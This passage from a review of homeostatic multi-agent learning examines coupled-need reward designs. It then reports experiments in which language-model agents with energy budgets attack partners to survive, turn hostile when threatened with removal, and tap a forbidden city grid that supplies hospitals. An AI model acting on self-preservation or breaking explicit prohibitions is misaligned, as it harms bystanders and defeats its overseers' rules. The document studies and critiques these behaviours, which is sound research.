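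Researchers had mixed agents' rewards this way years earlier. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studied games in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after it alone does badly. It gave an agent the utility (1 − α)R_own + αR_partner. Dividing by 1 − α turns this into R_own + wR_partner with w = α/(1 − α), so Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1/3. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) mixes an agent's own reward with the group's total, and for two agents its mixing weight equals w.

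The older work also shows that agents don't need a body for this to work. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first trained seven agents to be selfish, then had them exchange a growing share of their rewards. In a game where apples regrow only if some remain, the group recovered its best total once each agent gave every other agent's reward a weight of w = 0.4. At a weight of one third, the average total was 295 instead of 540. In a second game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the group needed a weight of 0.5 to reach its best total, though it came close at 0.4. These agents had no energy levels and couldn't starve, yet they began to cooperate at about the weight that Yoshida and Man chose.

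Two papers had already objected to building concern for others into the reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, say that it requires the strong assumption that agents "can be forced to be prosocial". *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) objects that such methods often don't explain where the extra reward comes from and rely on an innate disposition of the agents. Both papers instead let agents give away some of their own reward. The same objection applies to coupled need, because the designer sets w and the agent can't change it.

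Some recent work explicitly rewards agents for helping. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), two agents take turns choosing between a safe and a risky lottery that affects both of them. The reward includes a penalty for the partner's shortfall, with a weight of 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.118, the last of which comes from fitted data. The paper calls this reward shaping, a term that would apply equally well to Yoshida and Man's coupling.

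### Paying for relief or paying for the act

A shared need is not fully equivalent to a reward for helping, and the difference favours Yoshida and Man. Their possessor earns reward when its partner's condition improves, whatever the cause, so it still has to learn that fetching and passing food improves that condition. A reward for passing food would remove part of this learning problem and could produce worse help.

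If the possessor on the strip earned a fixed bonus for every meal it passed, it would pass as often as it could, about once every ten steps. The partner would gain 0.1 units from each meal and use 0.03 between meals. Starting at the setpoint, it would exceed the upper limit of 1 after about 150 steps, ending the episode in less than half the time that starvation takes. A coupled possessor, by contrast, has a reason to stop passing meals once its partner reaches the setpoint.

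The designers built in a concern for the partner's state, and the agents learned how to act on it. This weakens the claim that helping emerged from self-regulation. Yoshida and Man's main comparison comes close to showing that agents help when they gain from a partner's relief and not otherwise.

When the partner's need is coupled but hidden, it enters only the reward that trains the possessor and is absent from the agent when it acts. If an experimenter set w to zero after training, the possessor would keep passing food because its learned policy would not change. It would therefore be hard to describe this agent as sharing its partner's distress.

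### A planner that scores only its own state

In Sanyal's agent, the partner's need affects the agent when it chooses an action. Sanyal (2026) first built the underlying controller for a single agent, in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, to study a theory of sensation. The controller doesn't learn, and its rules and parameters are fixed by hand. It chooses by simulating the result of each possible action and scoring it.

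The social version gives each agent an energy level E between 0 and 1:

E(t+1) = E(t) − c_b − c_m·a − c_h·h + g_e·e + g_p·p.

The agent loses a basal amount of energy c_b at every step, plus c_m if it moves and c_h if it touches a hazard. It gains g_e from eating and g_p from a passed meal. The letters a, h, e and p indicate which of these events happened, and the program limits the result to between 0 and 1.

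The agent compares its estimate of its own energy with a setpoint, does the same for its partner, and adds the two deficits:

d = d_own + w · d_partner.

Sanyal calls d coupled distress. A surplus counts as zero, so overfeeding does no harm in this model. The agent uses d to predict its own energy, and the prediction error is the gap between its predicted and true energy. Coupled distress and prediction error determine two internal readings, valence (how close things are to the setpoint) and arousal (how large the error and the demand are).

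The score of an action is 2.0 times the predicted valence, minus 1.2 times arousal, minus 0.8 times a lingering sensory signal, minus 0.4 times the error in the agent's energy balance. All four terms describe the agent itself, and none refers explicitly to its partner. Sanyal concludes that the coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus", because the partner's state disturbs the agent's internal error before any action is scored.

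Substitution brings the partner back in. Suppose valence starts at 1 and falls by k for each unit of coupled distress. The first part of the score is then

2 · (1 − k·d) = 2 − 2k · d_own − 2kw · d_partner.

The last term penalizes the partner's deficit, with a weight the designer sets through w. The planner must also forecast the partner's energy, because passing food could not otherwise improve its score. "Self-directed" accurately describes how Sanyal wrote the score, but the score still depends on the partner's welfare.

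The route through the agent's own energy is also less like shared hunger than it sounds. In the printed equations, higher distress lowers the energy that the agent predicts for itself. Its true energy is then higher than predicted, and the correction raises its self-estimate. A starving partner therefore makes the agent slightly overestimate its own reserve instead of registering hunger, so the pressure to help has to come from coupled distress in the score.

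### One meal, and a walk down a corridor

In the one-step task, the possessor has 0.55 units of energy and one item of food, and its partner has 0.20 units of energy. The possessor can eat the food, pass it or do nothing. Because there is only one step, Sanyal can calculate the best choice exactly for any weight w. The best choice changes from eating to passing at w ≈ 0.91.

The final energies explain why the switch comes close to w = 1. A meal adds 0.25 units to the agent that eats it, and each agent uses about 0.01 during the step. If both stay below the setpoint, eating reduces the possessor's deficit by 0.25 and passing reduces the partner's by the same amount, so the two choices would tie at w = 1 if distress were the only term in the score. The small gap between the switch and 1 could come from the other terms, or from a setpoint slightly below the possessor's final level, which would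 waste part of its meal.

Much of the 0.91 threshold, which seems to demand nearly complete concern for the partner, comes from adding deficits without squaring them. The possessor therefore gets no extra reward for feeding the agent in greater need. With a setpoint of 0.8 and squared deficits, the threshold for the same two outcomes would be about 0.28. At Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, the possessor would then share the food, whereas in Sanyal's version it eats.

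In the second task, the possessor starts in the middle of a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in between. The episode lasts 18 steps, and the possessor plans up to 10 steps ahead. Without coupling, it walks left, picks up and eats the food, then stands idle while its partner's energy runs down. With coupling, it carries the food the length of the corridor and passes it to the partner at step 9, just within its planning horizon.

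| Outcome | One step, no coupling | One step, coupled | Corridor, no coupling | Corridor, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessor's final energy | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.745 | 0.605 |
| Partner's final energy | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Total for the pair | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.765 | 0.875 |
| Share of runs with help | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the one-step task, helping only moves energy from one agent to the other. In the corridor, the possessor gives up 0.14 units and its partner gains 0.25, so the pair gains 0.11 units in total. Sanyal's measure of mutual viability rises from 0.15 to 0.33.

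Letting the agent observe its partner without coupling changed nothing in either task, and it could not have, because with w = 0 the program has no path from the partner's energy to the score. Yoshida and Man's learners, by contrast, received the partner's energy as an input to a network that could have used it. Sanyal acknowledges this difference and limits the negative result to this architecture, leaving open whether observation could support helping in richer systems.

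Adding observation to coupling made no difference either. In Sanyal's program, unlike in Yoshida and Man's, the agent already has access to its partner's true energy level through the coupling when it chooses an action, so observing that level separately adds no information.

Sanyal repeated every condition with 64 random seeds, but the tasks are deterministic and all the repeats were identical. A help rate of 1 therefore means that one sequence of events ended in help, and Sanyal uses the repeats only to check that the program is reproducible. Varying the starting energies would be more informative. The exact solver could compute the switching weight for every combination of the two agents' energies, which would show how much the result depends on the partner starting at 0.20.

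### Cutting the link

Sanyal also ran lesion tests, which disable parts of the coupled agent. The agent kept helping after a sham lesion, a control that leaves the coupling intact. It stopped helping in both tasks when the coupling was removed, and also when the partner signal was shuffled, which gives the agent an incorrect value for its partner's energy. In the corridor, both of these lesions lowered the partner's final energy from 0.27 back to 0.02.

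Removing the coupling returns the agent to the uncoupled condition, in which it had already failed to help. The test therefore shows little more than that the program has no hidden second route to helping, though this is worth checking in a controller with a recurrent loop and several internal signals. Similarly, cutting the loop that prolongs a signal in the single-agent controller naturally shortened the signal. Sanyal conceded this and treated that lesion mainly as a check on the implementation.

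The shuffled signal is a better control, because the agent still receives an extra number and only its accuracy changes. Helping stopped, so a second input alone does not produce it. But the outcome must depend on which false value the agent gets. If the signal falsely indicates that a full partner is starving, the agent should still pass it food. Reporting help across a range of false values would test whether the agent follows the signal regardless of its accuracy.

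Neither lesion tests the sceptic's objection, because the same planner with an explicit bonus for its partner's welfare would respond in the same way. It would stop helping if the bonus were deleted or calculated from a wrong value, and the rest of the planner would be unchanged. The missing comparison is between the coupled planner and one with this bonus at a matching weight.

The lesions do distinguish a planner from a trained policy. Sanyal's agent stops helping as soon as the link is removed, whereas a trained agent with a fixed policy would keep helping. This makes it easier to change the agent's concern for others while it is running, but a planner with an explicit bonus for helping would have the same advantage.

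### Where more concern doesn't help

In the corridor, Sanyal then varied the coupling weight (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) together with what the paper calls metabolic load (low, medium or high).

At low load, the agent helped at every weight from 0.25 upwards. (The abstract says above 0.25, but the results section and the figure both include it.) Since 0.25 was the smallest positive weight tested, the true threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 0.25. With greater concern, mutual viability went up and down rather than improving steadily, and the burden on the helper rose sharply at w = 1. At medium and high load, the agent did not help at any tested weight, and mutual viability stayed near 0.038 and 0.024 respectively.

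The low threshold looks inconsistent with the 0.91 of the one-step task. Sanyal attributes the gap to the different layout, planning horizon and metabolic costs. The possessor's own need may also matter. If it is already near its setpoint when it picks up the food, eating relieves little distress, so even a small weight on the partner can be enough to make it share.

Load changed basal energy use, the energy used in moving and the energy gained from food all at once, so the sweep doesn't establish that hunger itself makes agents less generous. Higher basal use drains both agents while the food is on its way. When moving uses more energy, the long walk to the partner becomes more draining than eating on the spot. If meals also restore less, the walk brings less relief for the same effort. Any of these changes could have stopped the helping, and only the first alters what an idle agent needs.

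The sweep also doesn't show whether the agent was unable or unwilling to help. A weight of 5 or 10 might have produced a rescue if one was possible but the agent would have lost too much by it, whereas no weight would have worked if a rescue was impossible within the planning horizon. Sanyal calls the result a feasibility boundary, which assumes that a rescue was impossible. Forcing the agent through the rescue at medium load and recording what happened to the partner would settle whether that assumption is right.

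### What a payment could not imitate

An agent that shares its partner's need makes the same choices as one rewarded for relieving that need whenever the objective splits into one part for the agent and another for its partner. Yoshida and Man's drive splits this way and Sanyal's coupled distress nearly does, but other designs would not.

Suppose an agent is 4 units short of food, its partner is 8 short, and the agent can either eat a 2-unit meal or pass it to the partner. The partner's need has a weight of w = 0.5. If the designer squares the two deficits separately, eating lowers the agent's drive by 12 and passing lowers it by 14, so the agent passes the meal. If the designer adds the weighted deficits first and squares the sum, the drive is (4 + 0.5 × 8)² = 64. Eating lowers it by 28 and passing by only 15, so the agent eats. Under this second formula, passing the meal would lower a full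 agent's drive by only 7, while under the first it would lower the drive by 14 whether the agent was hungry or full. An experimenter could remove the option of eating and measure how far a hungry agent and a full one will walk to feed the partner. If the distance changes with the helper's own hunger, a fixed reward for the partner's relief can't explain the behaviour.

An objective can depart from simple mixing without involving a need. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues penalise an agent when the ratio of its own reward to the others' average reward departs from a target. That objective doesn't split into separate terms for the agent's own reward and the others' rewards either, although their agents have no internal levels. The walking test could therefore rule out a simple payment without proving that the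 agent shares a need.

A shared need and a reward for helping would also differ if the agent could look away. When coupling works through what an agent perceives, a partner 6 units short adds 0.5 × 6² = 18 to the agent's drive. Feeding the partner 2 units removes 10 of this, while looking away removes all 18 until the agent looks again. An agent rewarded for its partner's actual relief would gain nothing by looking away. Neither experiment tested this, because Yoshida and Man's possessors could not avoid the partner's expression and Sanyal's agent receives the partner's energy level wherever it stands. If agents could look away, a shared need might be a less reliable motive for helping than a reward.

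A shared need might also change behaviour that has nothing to do with helping. If the agent can't reach its partner, a separate term for the partner's welfare adds the same amount to every option and leaves the choice unchanged. In Sanyal's controller, distress also raises arousal, which can make the agent more cautious. A test from the single-agent study could measure this effect. In that test, the agent touches a hazard once and the experimenter then removes the hazard. The version with valence and arousal kept planning cautious turns for about 90 steps, compared with 5 for the versions without them. Repeating the test beside a partner the agent can't reach, once with the partner starving and once with it well fed, would show whether the partner's hunger makes the agent's caution last longer.

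## Do language-model agents with energy budgets share or attack?

Language-model agents do both, depending on the model and the wording of the instructions. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), two agents ran low on energy with no food in sight. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, while those running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent.

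### A number in the prompt

A language-model agent's energy is a number in its prompt, the text that the model receives at each step. A separate program subtracts the energy the agent uses, adds the energy it gets from food and writes the new total into the next prompt. When an agent "dies", the program stops sending it prompts. Hunger or death changes the reward for the trained agents in earlier sections, and training then adjusts their policy, but the language model receives no reward and its parameters stay the same even when its agents starve.

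These agents therefore have no drive as the earlier formulas define it. Any concern for survival must come from the model's earlier training or from the instructions. The agents can still adapt to what they read. When Hansen and colleagues deleted the record of past rounds from the prompts of agents competing for energy, the share of attempted jobs that were hard rose from 38 to 57 per cent, apparently because the agents no longer saw how often they had failed.

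### Forty units of energy and no food

Masumori and Ikegami's world is a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources, each worth 50 units. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put, 1 to send a message and 150 to reproduce. It can give energy to a nearby agent, or kill one and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules and the fact that an agent without energy dies, but it sets no goal. Each agent sees only the squares around it and keeps notes from its last three steps.

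With food available and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1 mini agents focused on reproducing and shared little.

To test extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and removed all the food. An agent that stays put lasts about 20 steps. If it kills its partner at once, it gains up to 20 more units and lasts about 40. Neither an attack nor a gift can raise the pair's combined total above about 40 steps of life. However, the agents have no information that the whole grid is empty, and an agent with 40 units can search twice as far for food as one with 20. That is a practical reason to put all the energy in one agent, though a gift would do this as well as a killing.

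The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but the percentages, all multiples of one sixth, and the standard deviations suggest six for each model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 shared in 16.7 per cent of trials, with an average of 0.333 times per trial and a standard deviation of 0.816. Six trials produce these figures if the agent shared twice in one and never in the others, but twelve trials can't. The table therefore converts the percentages into trials out of six. For the "game" columns, the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

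| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the standard prompt, three of the eight models neither attacked nor shared in any trial. In many trials the agents searched for food together until both ran out of energy.

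Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive and that the problem may grow as models improve. Their table gives little support for this, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Newer models have superseded all eight models they tested, so the counts may not describe current systems.

### One sentence about a game

The added sentence changed neither the agents' energy nor the rules. Across all eight models, the number of trials with an attack fell from 11 to 4 out of 48, and the number with sharing rose from 6 to 11. GPT-4o changed most, from attacking in five of its six trials to attacking in one. With so few trials, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100 (Fisher's exact test), so the result needs repeating.

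Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, attacked in half the trials under both prompts. The paper's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are inconsistent. The table shows attacks in half the standard trials and none in the game, but according to the text, it stopped attacking only under the standard prompt.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a real survival instinct, because they nearly disappear when the model is told it is only playing. Another possibility is that the standard prompt resembles the start of a survival story, and the model continues it in the usual way. In the prompt, agents can "attack and kill" each other and are asked for their "thoughts and feelings". The researchers report similar behaviour when "attack and kill" is replaced with milder phrases, so that phrase alone probably isn't responsible, although they give no figures. They leave open whether the models form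 real goals or match patterns in human writing.

A second test casts doubt on the idea that a single survival instinct explains both attacking for energy and avoiding danger. The researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version the path was safe, and in the other it crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o obeyed in every safe run but in only a third of the poisonous ones, which fits its readiness to kill for energy. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which killed its partner in half the standard trials, walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its energy away, yet it crossed the poison in only a third of runs.

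The models' behavior in the two tests seems to reflect several separate habits, such as following orders, heeding warnings and helping others, and the balance among them differs by model. If a single concern for survival explained both results, the models that killed to stay alive should also have avoided the poison.

Two projects from 2026 describe related behaviour in more open settings. In *TerraLingua*, the prompt includes each agent's remaining energy and lifetime. In one log, an agent repeatedly took energy from another, 5 units at a time, until the conflict escalated and the thief withdrew. *OpenLife* gave six agents online access and deducted every call to their language model from an energy budget. It describes them as saving energy, waiting and changing strategy under this pressure. It also acknowledges that the agents could find out online that they were part of an artificial-life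 experiment. They may then learn how they are expected to behave, even if this isn't in the prompt.

### Threats without hunger

A threat of removal can make language models more hostile even without an energy budget. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, the models were told in the prompt that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model then rated the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery.

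The combined score for these behaviours rose from 0.25 to 1.15 on open-ended research questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. On questions with a definite answer, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. Boasting increased most, followed by inflammatory language and then personal attacks, so reading the score as a measure of aggression would exaggerate the hostility. The contest also made the answers worse, and the score for factual accuracy on the persuasive essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

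The experiment combined the threat of removal with a rule that only one agent could win, so it can't show which caused the change. Debaters might boast just as much if they were competing for a prize. Adding a judge who commented fairly on the quality of each answer reduced the scores to 0.55 and 0.71, even though the threat remained in the prompt. The models were responding to the whole situation described in the text, not only to the threat of removal.

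### Helping agents that have shut down

Hansen and colleagues ran an economy of five agents, three on small models and two on larger ones that spent more energy on each token. The agents had to stay active and maximise either their own energy or the group's total. The researchers ran each version five times, for 30 rounds each time.

| Agent and model | Active rounds, own-energy goal | Active rounds, group goal | Donations as a share of actions, group goal |
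|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| 2, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| 3, Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| 4, Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| 5, Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

In the standard setting, agents with the own-energy goal never donated, even though the two larger agents shut down in every run. With the group goal, agents 4 and 5 received 59 donations over the five runs, and no other agent received more than 3. Some donors gave away so much energy that they shut down. Agent 1, which donated the most, shut down this way in two of the five runs.

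The donations shifted active rounds from the small agents to the large ones but hardly increased the total. Summing the rows gives 109.2 active rounds per run for the five agents combined with the own-energy goal and 112.2 with the group goal, out of a possible 150.

Helping the larger agents was also a poor way to pursue the group goal. Under that goal, agent 4 earned about 0.45 units from jobs for every unit it spent, and agent 5 earned 0.36. If agent 5 used donated energy as it used the rest, a gift of 100 units brought back only 36. An agent trying to maximise the group's total energy should have left agent 5 switched off. Hansen and colleagues think the donors were trying to preserve the group's capacity to earn. If so, the donors misjudged that capacity. They may also have taken the instruction as a general request to look after everyone.

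In another variant, the experimenters deducted the same small amount of energy per token from every model. No agent shut down or donated energy, whichever goal the prompt set. The agents had more energy to spare than before, so a shortage can't explain why the donations stopped. The agents appear to have donated mainly to restart others that had shut down, rather than to even out differences between agents that were still running.

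In these four combinations, neither the wording nor the energy budget produced donations on its own. Agents donated only when the prompt gave them a shared goal and a partner had shut down.

The group goal resembles coupled need, but it is a simple total, so every unit of energy counts the same, unlike in the squared drive. Transferring energy therefore raises the total only if the recipient earns more with it. The prompt did not give needy agents extra weight, yet the donors favoured agents that had run out of energy.

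### Six jobs for five agents

When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs to 6 per round, the small agents with the own-energy goal stayed active throughout. Among the larger agents with that goal, agent 4's average number of active rounds fell from 14.0 to 9.2, while agent 5's rose from 5.2 to 7.2. With the group goal, agents 2 and 3 became more efficient and now earned more energy than they used. They tried more hard jobs, succeeded at more of them and used less energy deciding what to do.

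Cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 reduced the most that five agents could earn in a round by only about a quarter, because each agent can attempt only one job per round. The maximum fell from 3,700 units, for completing the four hard jobs and one medium job, to 2,800. The drop was smaller once the larger agents had shut down. The experiment mainly reduced the agents' choice of jobs, so it is weak evidence about how they behave when there isn't enough for everyone.

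The smaller choice brought more clashes, in which several agents attempted the same job and split the reward. Clashes rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run with the own-energy goal and from 8.6 to 10.0 with the group goal. A clash reduces what each agent earns, but it may be accidental, since agents choose without seeing one another's final decisions.

When sabotage was available, only agent 4 used it, four times and only with the own-energy goal. Sabotage may have been rare partly because it used up the agent's turn, so the agent gave up the chance to earn several hundred units to spoil one job out of twelve. Agents with the own-energy goal could also try to get ahead without using a turn. In the discussion before each round, they more often recommended the same job to several rivals without taking it themselves, and some asked competitors for donations.

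### Taking power from hospitals

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested what agents do when they can save themselves by harming people outside the group. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four agents running on the same model must survive 13 turns, using 1 unit of power per turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or tap a city grid for 10 units. Each agent reads in its prompt that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, that tapping it harms people and that agents are forbidden to use it. The prompt also lists survival as the agent's primary goal.

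The agents start with 10, 15 or 30 units each, and the battery holds the same amount as one agent. The researchers calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to last the game. Agents that start with 15 or 30 therefore need no extra power. Those that start with 10 can all survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery.

The researchers ran 11 models ten times at each starting power level. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. Five models changed their behaviour significantly when power was scarce. For example, when Qwen 2.5 72B's agents started with 30 units, more than twice the power they needed, they tapped the grid an average of 19.7 times per game. That is nearly two thirds of the 31.3 taps they averaged when they started with 10. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the averages were 18.0 and 21.0, a ratio of about six sevenths. Scarcity made these models behave worse, but most of their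 tapping can't be due to need.

Agents gave one another almost no power. The game offers little reason to give, although Mohammadi and Yavari see this result as a basic limitation of the models. All four agents start with equal reserves, so none has a surplus to give in the scarce version or needs extra power in the other two. An agent must also be at the same table as another to give it power, and walking there takes a whole turn. The prompt includes a warning not to waste turns on talking. In the economy run by Hansen and colleagues, by contrast, donors often had a surplus and could see which agents had shut down.

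### Changing the words and the reserve together

Mohammadi and Yavari also added two lines to the prompt for two of the worst-behaved models. In the first, they told the agent that it feels guilty when it taps the grid and wants to make up for it. In the second, they told it that giving or receiving power feels satisfying. The table shows how often agents tapped the grid, as a percentage of their active turns.

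| Model and prompt | Start with 30 | Start with 15 | Start with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, standard | 37% | 53% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with guilt lines | 3% | 11% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, standard | 47% | 65% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with guilt lines | 5% | 14% | 16% |

The guilt lines lowered the tapping rate by 20 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model and the starting power. Reducing the starting power from 30 to 10 raised the rate by 11 to 37 points. For Gemini, the guilt lines had a larger effect than the reduction in power at every starting level. For Qwen, they almost eliminated tapping when power was plentiful but prevented only a third of it when power was scarce and agents had the most to gain from tapping.

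These figures show that experimenters can't measure the effect of scarcity under one prompt and assume it will be the same under another. They don't establish that wording generally matters more than energy, because a milder line about guilt might have had a smaller effect, and a starting reserve of 2 units might have had a larger one.

The program also warned an agent that it was in a personal crisis whenever its power fell below 5 units. An agent that starts with 10 units and takes nothing sees this warning after about six turns, while one that starts with 30 never sees it. The warning may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of scarcity. It can't explain all of it, because agents that started with 15 units could have played most of the game without seeing the warning, yet they tapped more than those that started with 30.

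Mohammadi and Yavari then made the guilt depend on the agent's conduct. A counter rises by 10 when an agent taps the grid and falls by 1 each turn, and while it is high, the prompt includes a sentence saying that the agent feels guilty. Like a homeostatic variable, the counter drifts on its own, but towards zero rather than away from a setpoint. It affects the model only through text. Qwen agents starting with 10 units tapped 6.9 times per game with the counter, compared with 20.8 with the permanent guilt lines. The researchers present the counter as clearly better than instructions alone, but for Gemini at the same level the figures were almost equal, at 8.2 and 8.5. With 30 units to start, both models tapped less with the permanent lines.

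The counter also led agents to apologise and give away power. Mohammadi and Yavari describe this as behaviour that the agents discovered without instruction, but the guilt sentence already describes the agent as having an impulse to rectify its mistake, so the agent only has to choose how to make amends.

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) kept the food shortage fixed and changed only the instructions. A robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and a third person had 100, and a language model had to plan the robot's first day. The standard prompt said that avoiding death was always the top priority and that the robot was physically able to rob or steal. In ten plans, DeepSeek-R1 produced 36 ethical violations, 17 of them thefts, while o4-mini produced 2 and DeepSeek-V3 none. When the researchers added a prompt about ethics, no model produced any violations. Each was a single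 plan for the first day, and the models might have behaved differently after several days without food.

Telling an agent to survive doesn't ensure that it acts on its energy level either. In a longer simulation by Chen and colleagues, each agent started with 15 units of food and had to eat three times a day to stay healthy. The robots running on GPT-4o didn't eat enough and died after an average of 2 days with 12 units left, so scarcity didn't cause their deaths.

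Of these experiments, only the one by Masumori and Ikegami tests attacks under a prompt with no stated goal of survival, so it is the best evidence that models have some tendency to protect their own survival without being told to. But its two-agent test used only one energy level, so it can't show how much low energy contributed to the attacks. GPT-4o agents shared often in the larger world and never in the standard two-agent trials. This suggests that scarcity matters, but the two settings also differed in the number of agents and the chance to reproduce. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* comes closer to isolating the effect of scarcity, because it varies the agents' need for food while giving them no advice on strategy, cooperation or survival.

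## Can the need for energy be varied separately from the harm of running out?

The need for energy can be varied separately from the harm of running out, up to a point. An experimenter can make an agent eat twice as often without changing how long it lasts on a full reserve, or halve how long it lasts without changing how often it must eat. The two are harder to separate when a hungry agent gets worse at feeding itself. None of the experiments described so far includes a method for separating them, so the derivation below starts from the energy budget that most of those experiments share.

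### Three settings and two ratios

An agent spends c units of energy per step, gains g from a meal and can hold at most B. The unit is arbitrary, so multiplying all three values by ten does not change the agent's problem. The problem therefore depends only on the ratios between them. The ratio c/g is the number of meals the agent needs per step, and B/c is the number of steps from full to empty.

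On Yoshida and Man's grid, an agent uses c = 0.003 units of energy per step and gains g = 0.1 per meal. The distance from the setpoint to the lower limit, B, is 1. The agent therefore needs a meal about every 33 steps and, starting at the setpoint, lasts about 333 steps without one. If F meals appear per step for N agents, the scarcity ratio is Fg/(Nc). The table shows how these quantities change when an experimenter doubles one or more settings and keeps the number of meals the same.

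| Change | Steps between meals | Steps until empty | Meals in a full reserve | Scarcity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 333 | 10 | Unchanged |
| Double c | 17 | 167 | 10 | Halved |
| Double c and g | 33 | 167 | 5 | Unchanged |
| Double c and B | 17 | 333 | 20 | Halved |
| Double c, g and B | 33 | 333 | 10 | Unchanged |

Doubling c alone changes the need, the time to empty and the scarcity ratio. Doubling c and g changes only the time to empty and the number of meals that fit in the reserve. Doubling c and B doubles the number of meals the agent needs, and halves the scarcity ratio unless the experimenter supplies twice as many meals. Doubling all three changes only the units.

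An experimenter can make the same changes more simply by leaving c alone, varying the need through the size of a meal, g, and varying the time to empty through the size of the reserve, B. This works because halving g has the same effect as doubling both c and B, and halving B has the same effect as doubling both c and g. Yoshida and Man varied the need this way by cutting the size of a meal in the open field to a third. An agent then needed three times as many meals, while its time to empty stayed at 1,000 steps, but their 2025 paper doesn't compare results for the two meal sizes.

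The number of meals in a full reserve, B/g, can't also stay fixed, because it is the product of the two ratios. If a reserve holds 5 meals instead of 10, each meal fills a larger share of it, so an agent that eats early is more likely to overshoot its setpoint.

Changing B also changes the reward. If the drive is the squared deviation, an agent with no energy has a drive of B², so doubling B quadruples it. If the agent can also earn points for something else, its hunger then counts four times as much relative to those points. Dividing the deviation by B before squaring it removes this side effect.

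A greater need also takes up more of an agent's time, however large its reserve. On the grid, the possessor takes 12 of every 33 steps to feed both agents. Doubling the need leaves 17 steps for those 12 steps of work, and tripling it leaves 11, so the possessor can't keep both agents fed, whatever weight it gives to its partner's drive. The higher loads in Sanyal's corridor may have made rescue impossible in a similar way, although they changed both spending and the gain from food.

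### How far ahead the agent looks

A reserve of 333 steps is long or short only relative to other times in the simulation, such as the time it takes to walk to the food or the agent's planning horizon. Yoshida and Man use a discount factor of 0.99 in all three worlds, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps.

On the grid, starvation carries 3.5 per cent of the weight of an immediate loss for an agent at its setpoint. Halving the time the reserve takes to run out raises this to 19 per cent. In the open field, where a full reserve lasts 1,000 steps, the figure is about 0.004 per cent, so such an agent has almost no reason to prepare for starvation.

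The danger starts to matter as the reserve falls. On the grid, an agent comes within 100 steps of the limit after using 70 per cent of its reserve. If the reserve lasts only 167 steps, the agent comes that close after using 40 per cent.

An experimenter could lower γ to 0.98 to restore starvation's original weight, but this would also reduce the value of every other delayed reward, including the relief of a partner at the far end of the strip. If the experimenter also halved all the distances and food intervals, the result would be the same experiment with longer time steps. It is more practical to keep γ fixed and report the time to empty as a multiple of the planning horizon. On the grid that multiple is 3.3. An experiment that finds no effect of vulnerability at that multiple might find one with γ = 0.999 and a horizon of 1,000 steps.

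### What happens at the limit

Depletion vulnerability has two parts that can vary independently. Exposure is the time until energy runs out, measured by B/c. Consequence is what happens when it runs out, which in earlier experiments ranges from almost nothing to removal of the agent.

| Consequence | Example |
|---|---|
| Little or nothing | In Sanyal's corridor, energy stops at 0, and the partner's death doesn't end the episode |
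| Lost reward | An agent at the campfire with no food left earns nothing from eating |
| Slower movement | The tired agent of Laurencon and colleagues can no longer run, and later can't walk |
| Immobility | In Yoshida and Man's field, an agent below −0.7 can't move |
| Removal | On their grid, the episode ends |

An experimenter can change the consequence of running out while keeping c, g and B fixed. On the grid, for instance, an agent that reached −1 could stay at that level until its next meal instead of ending the episode. Its need and exposure would not change.

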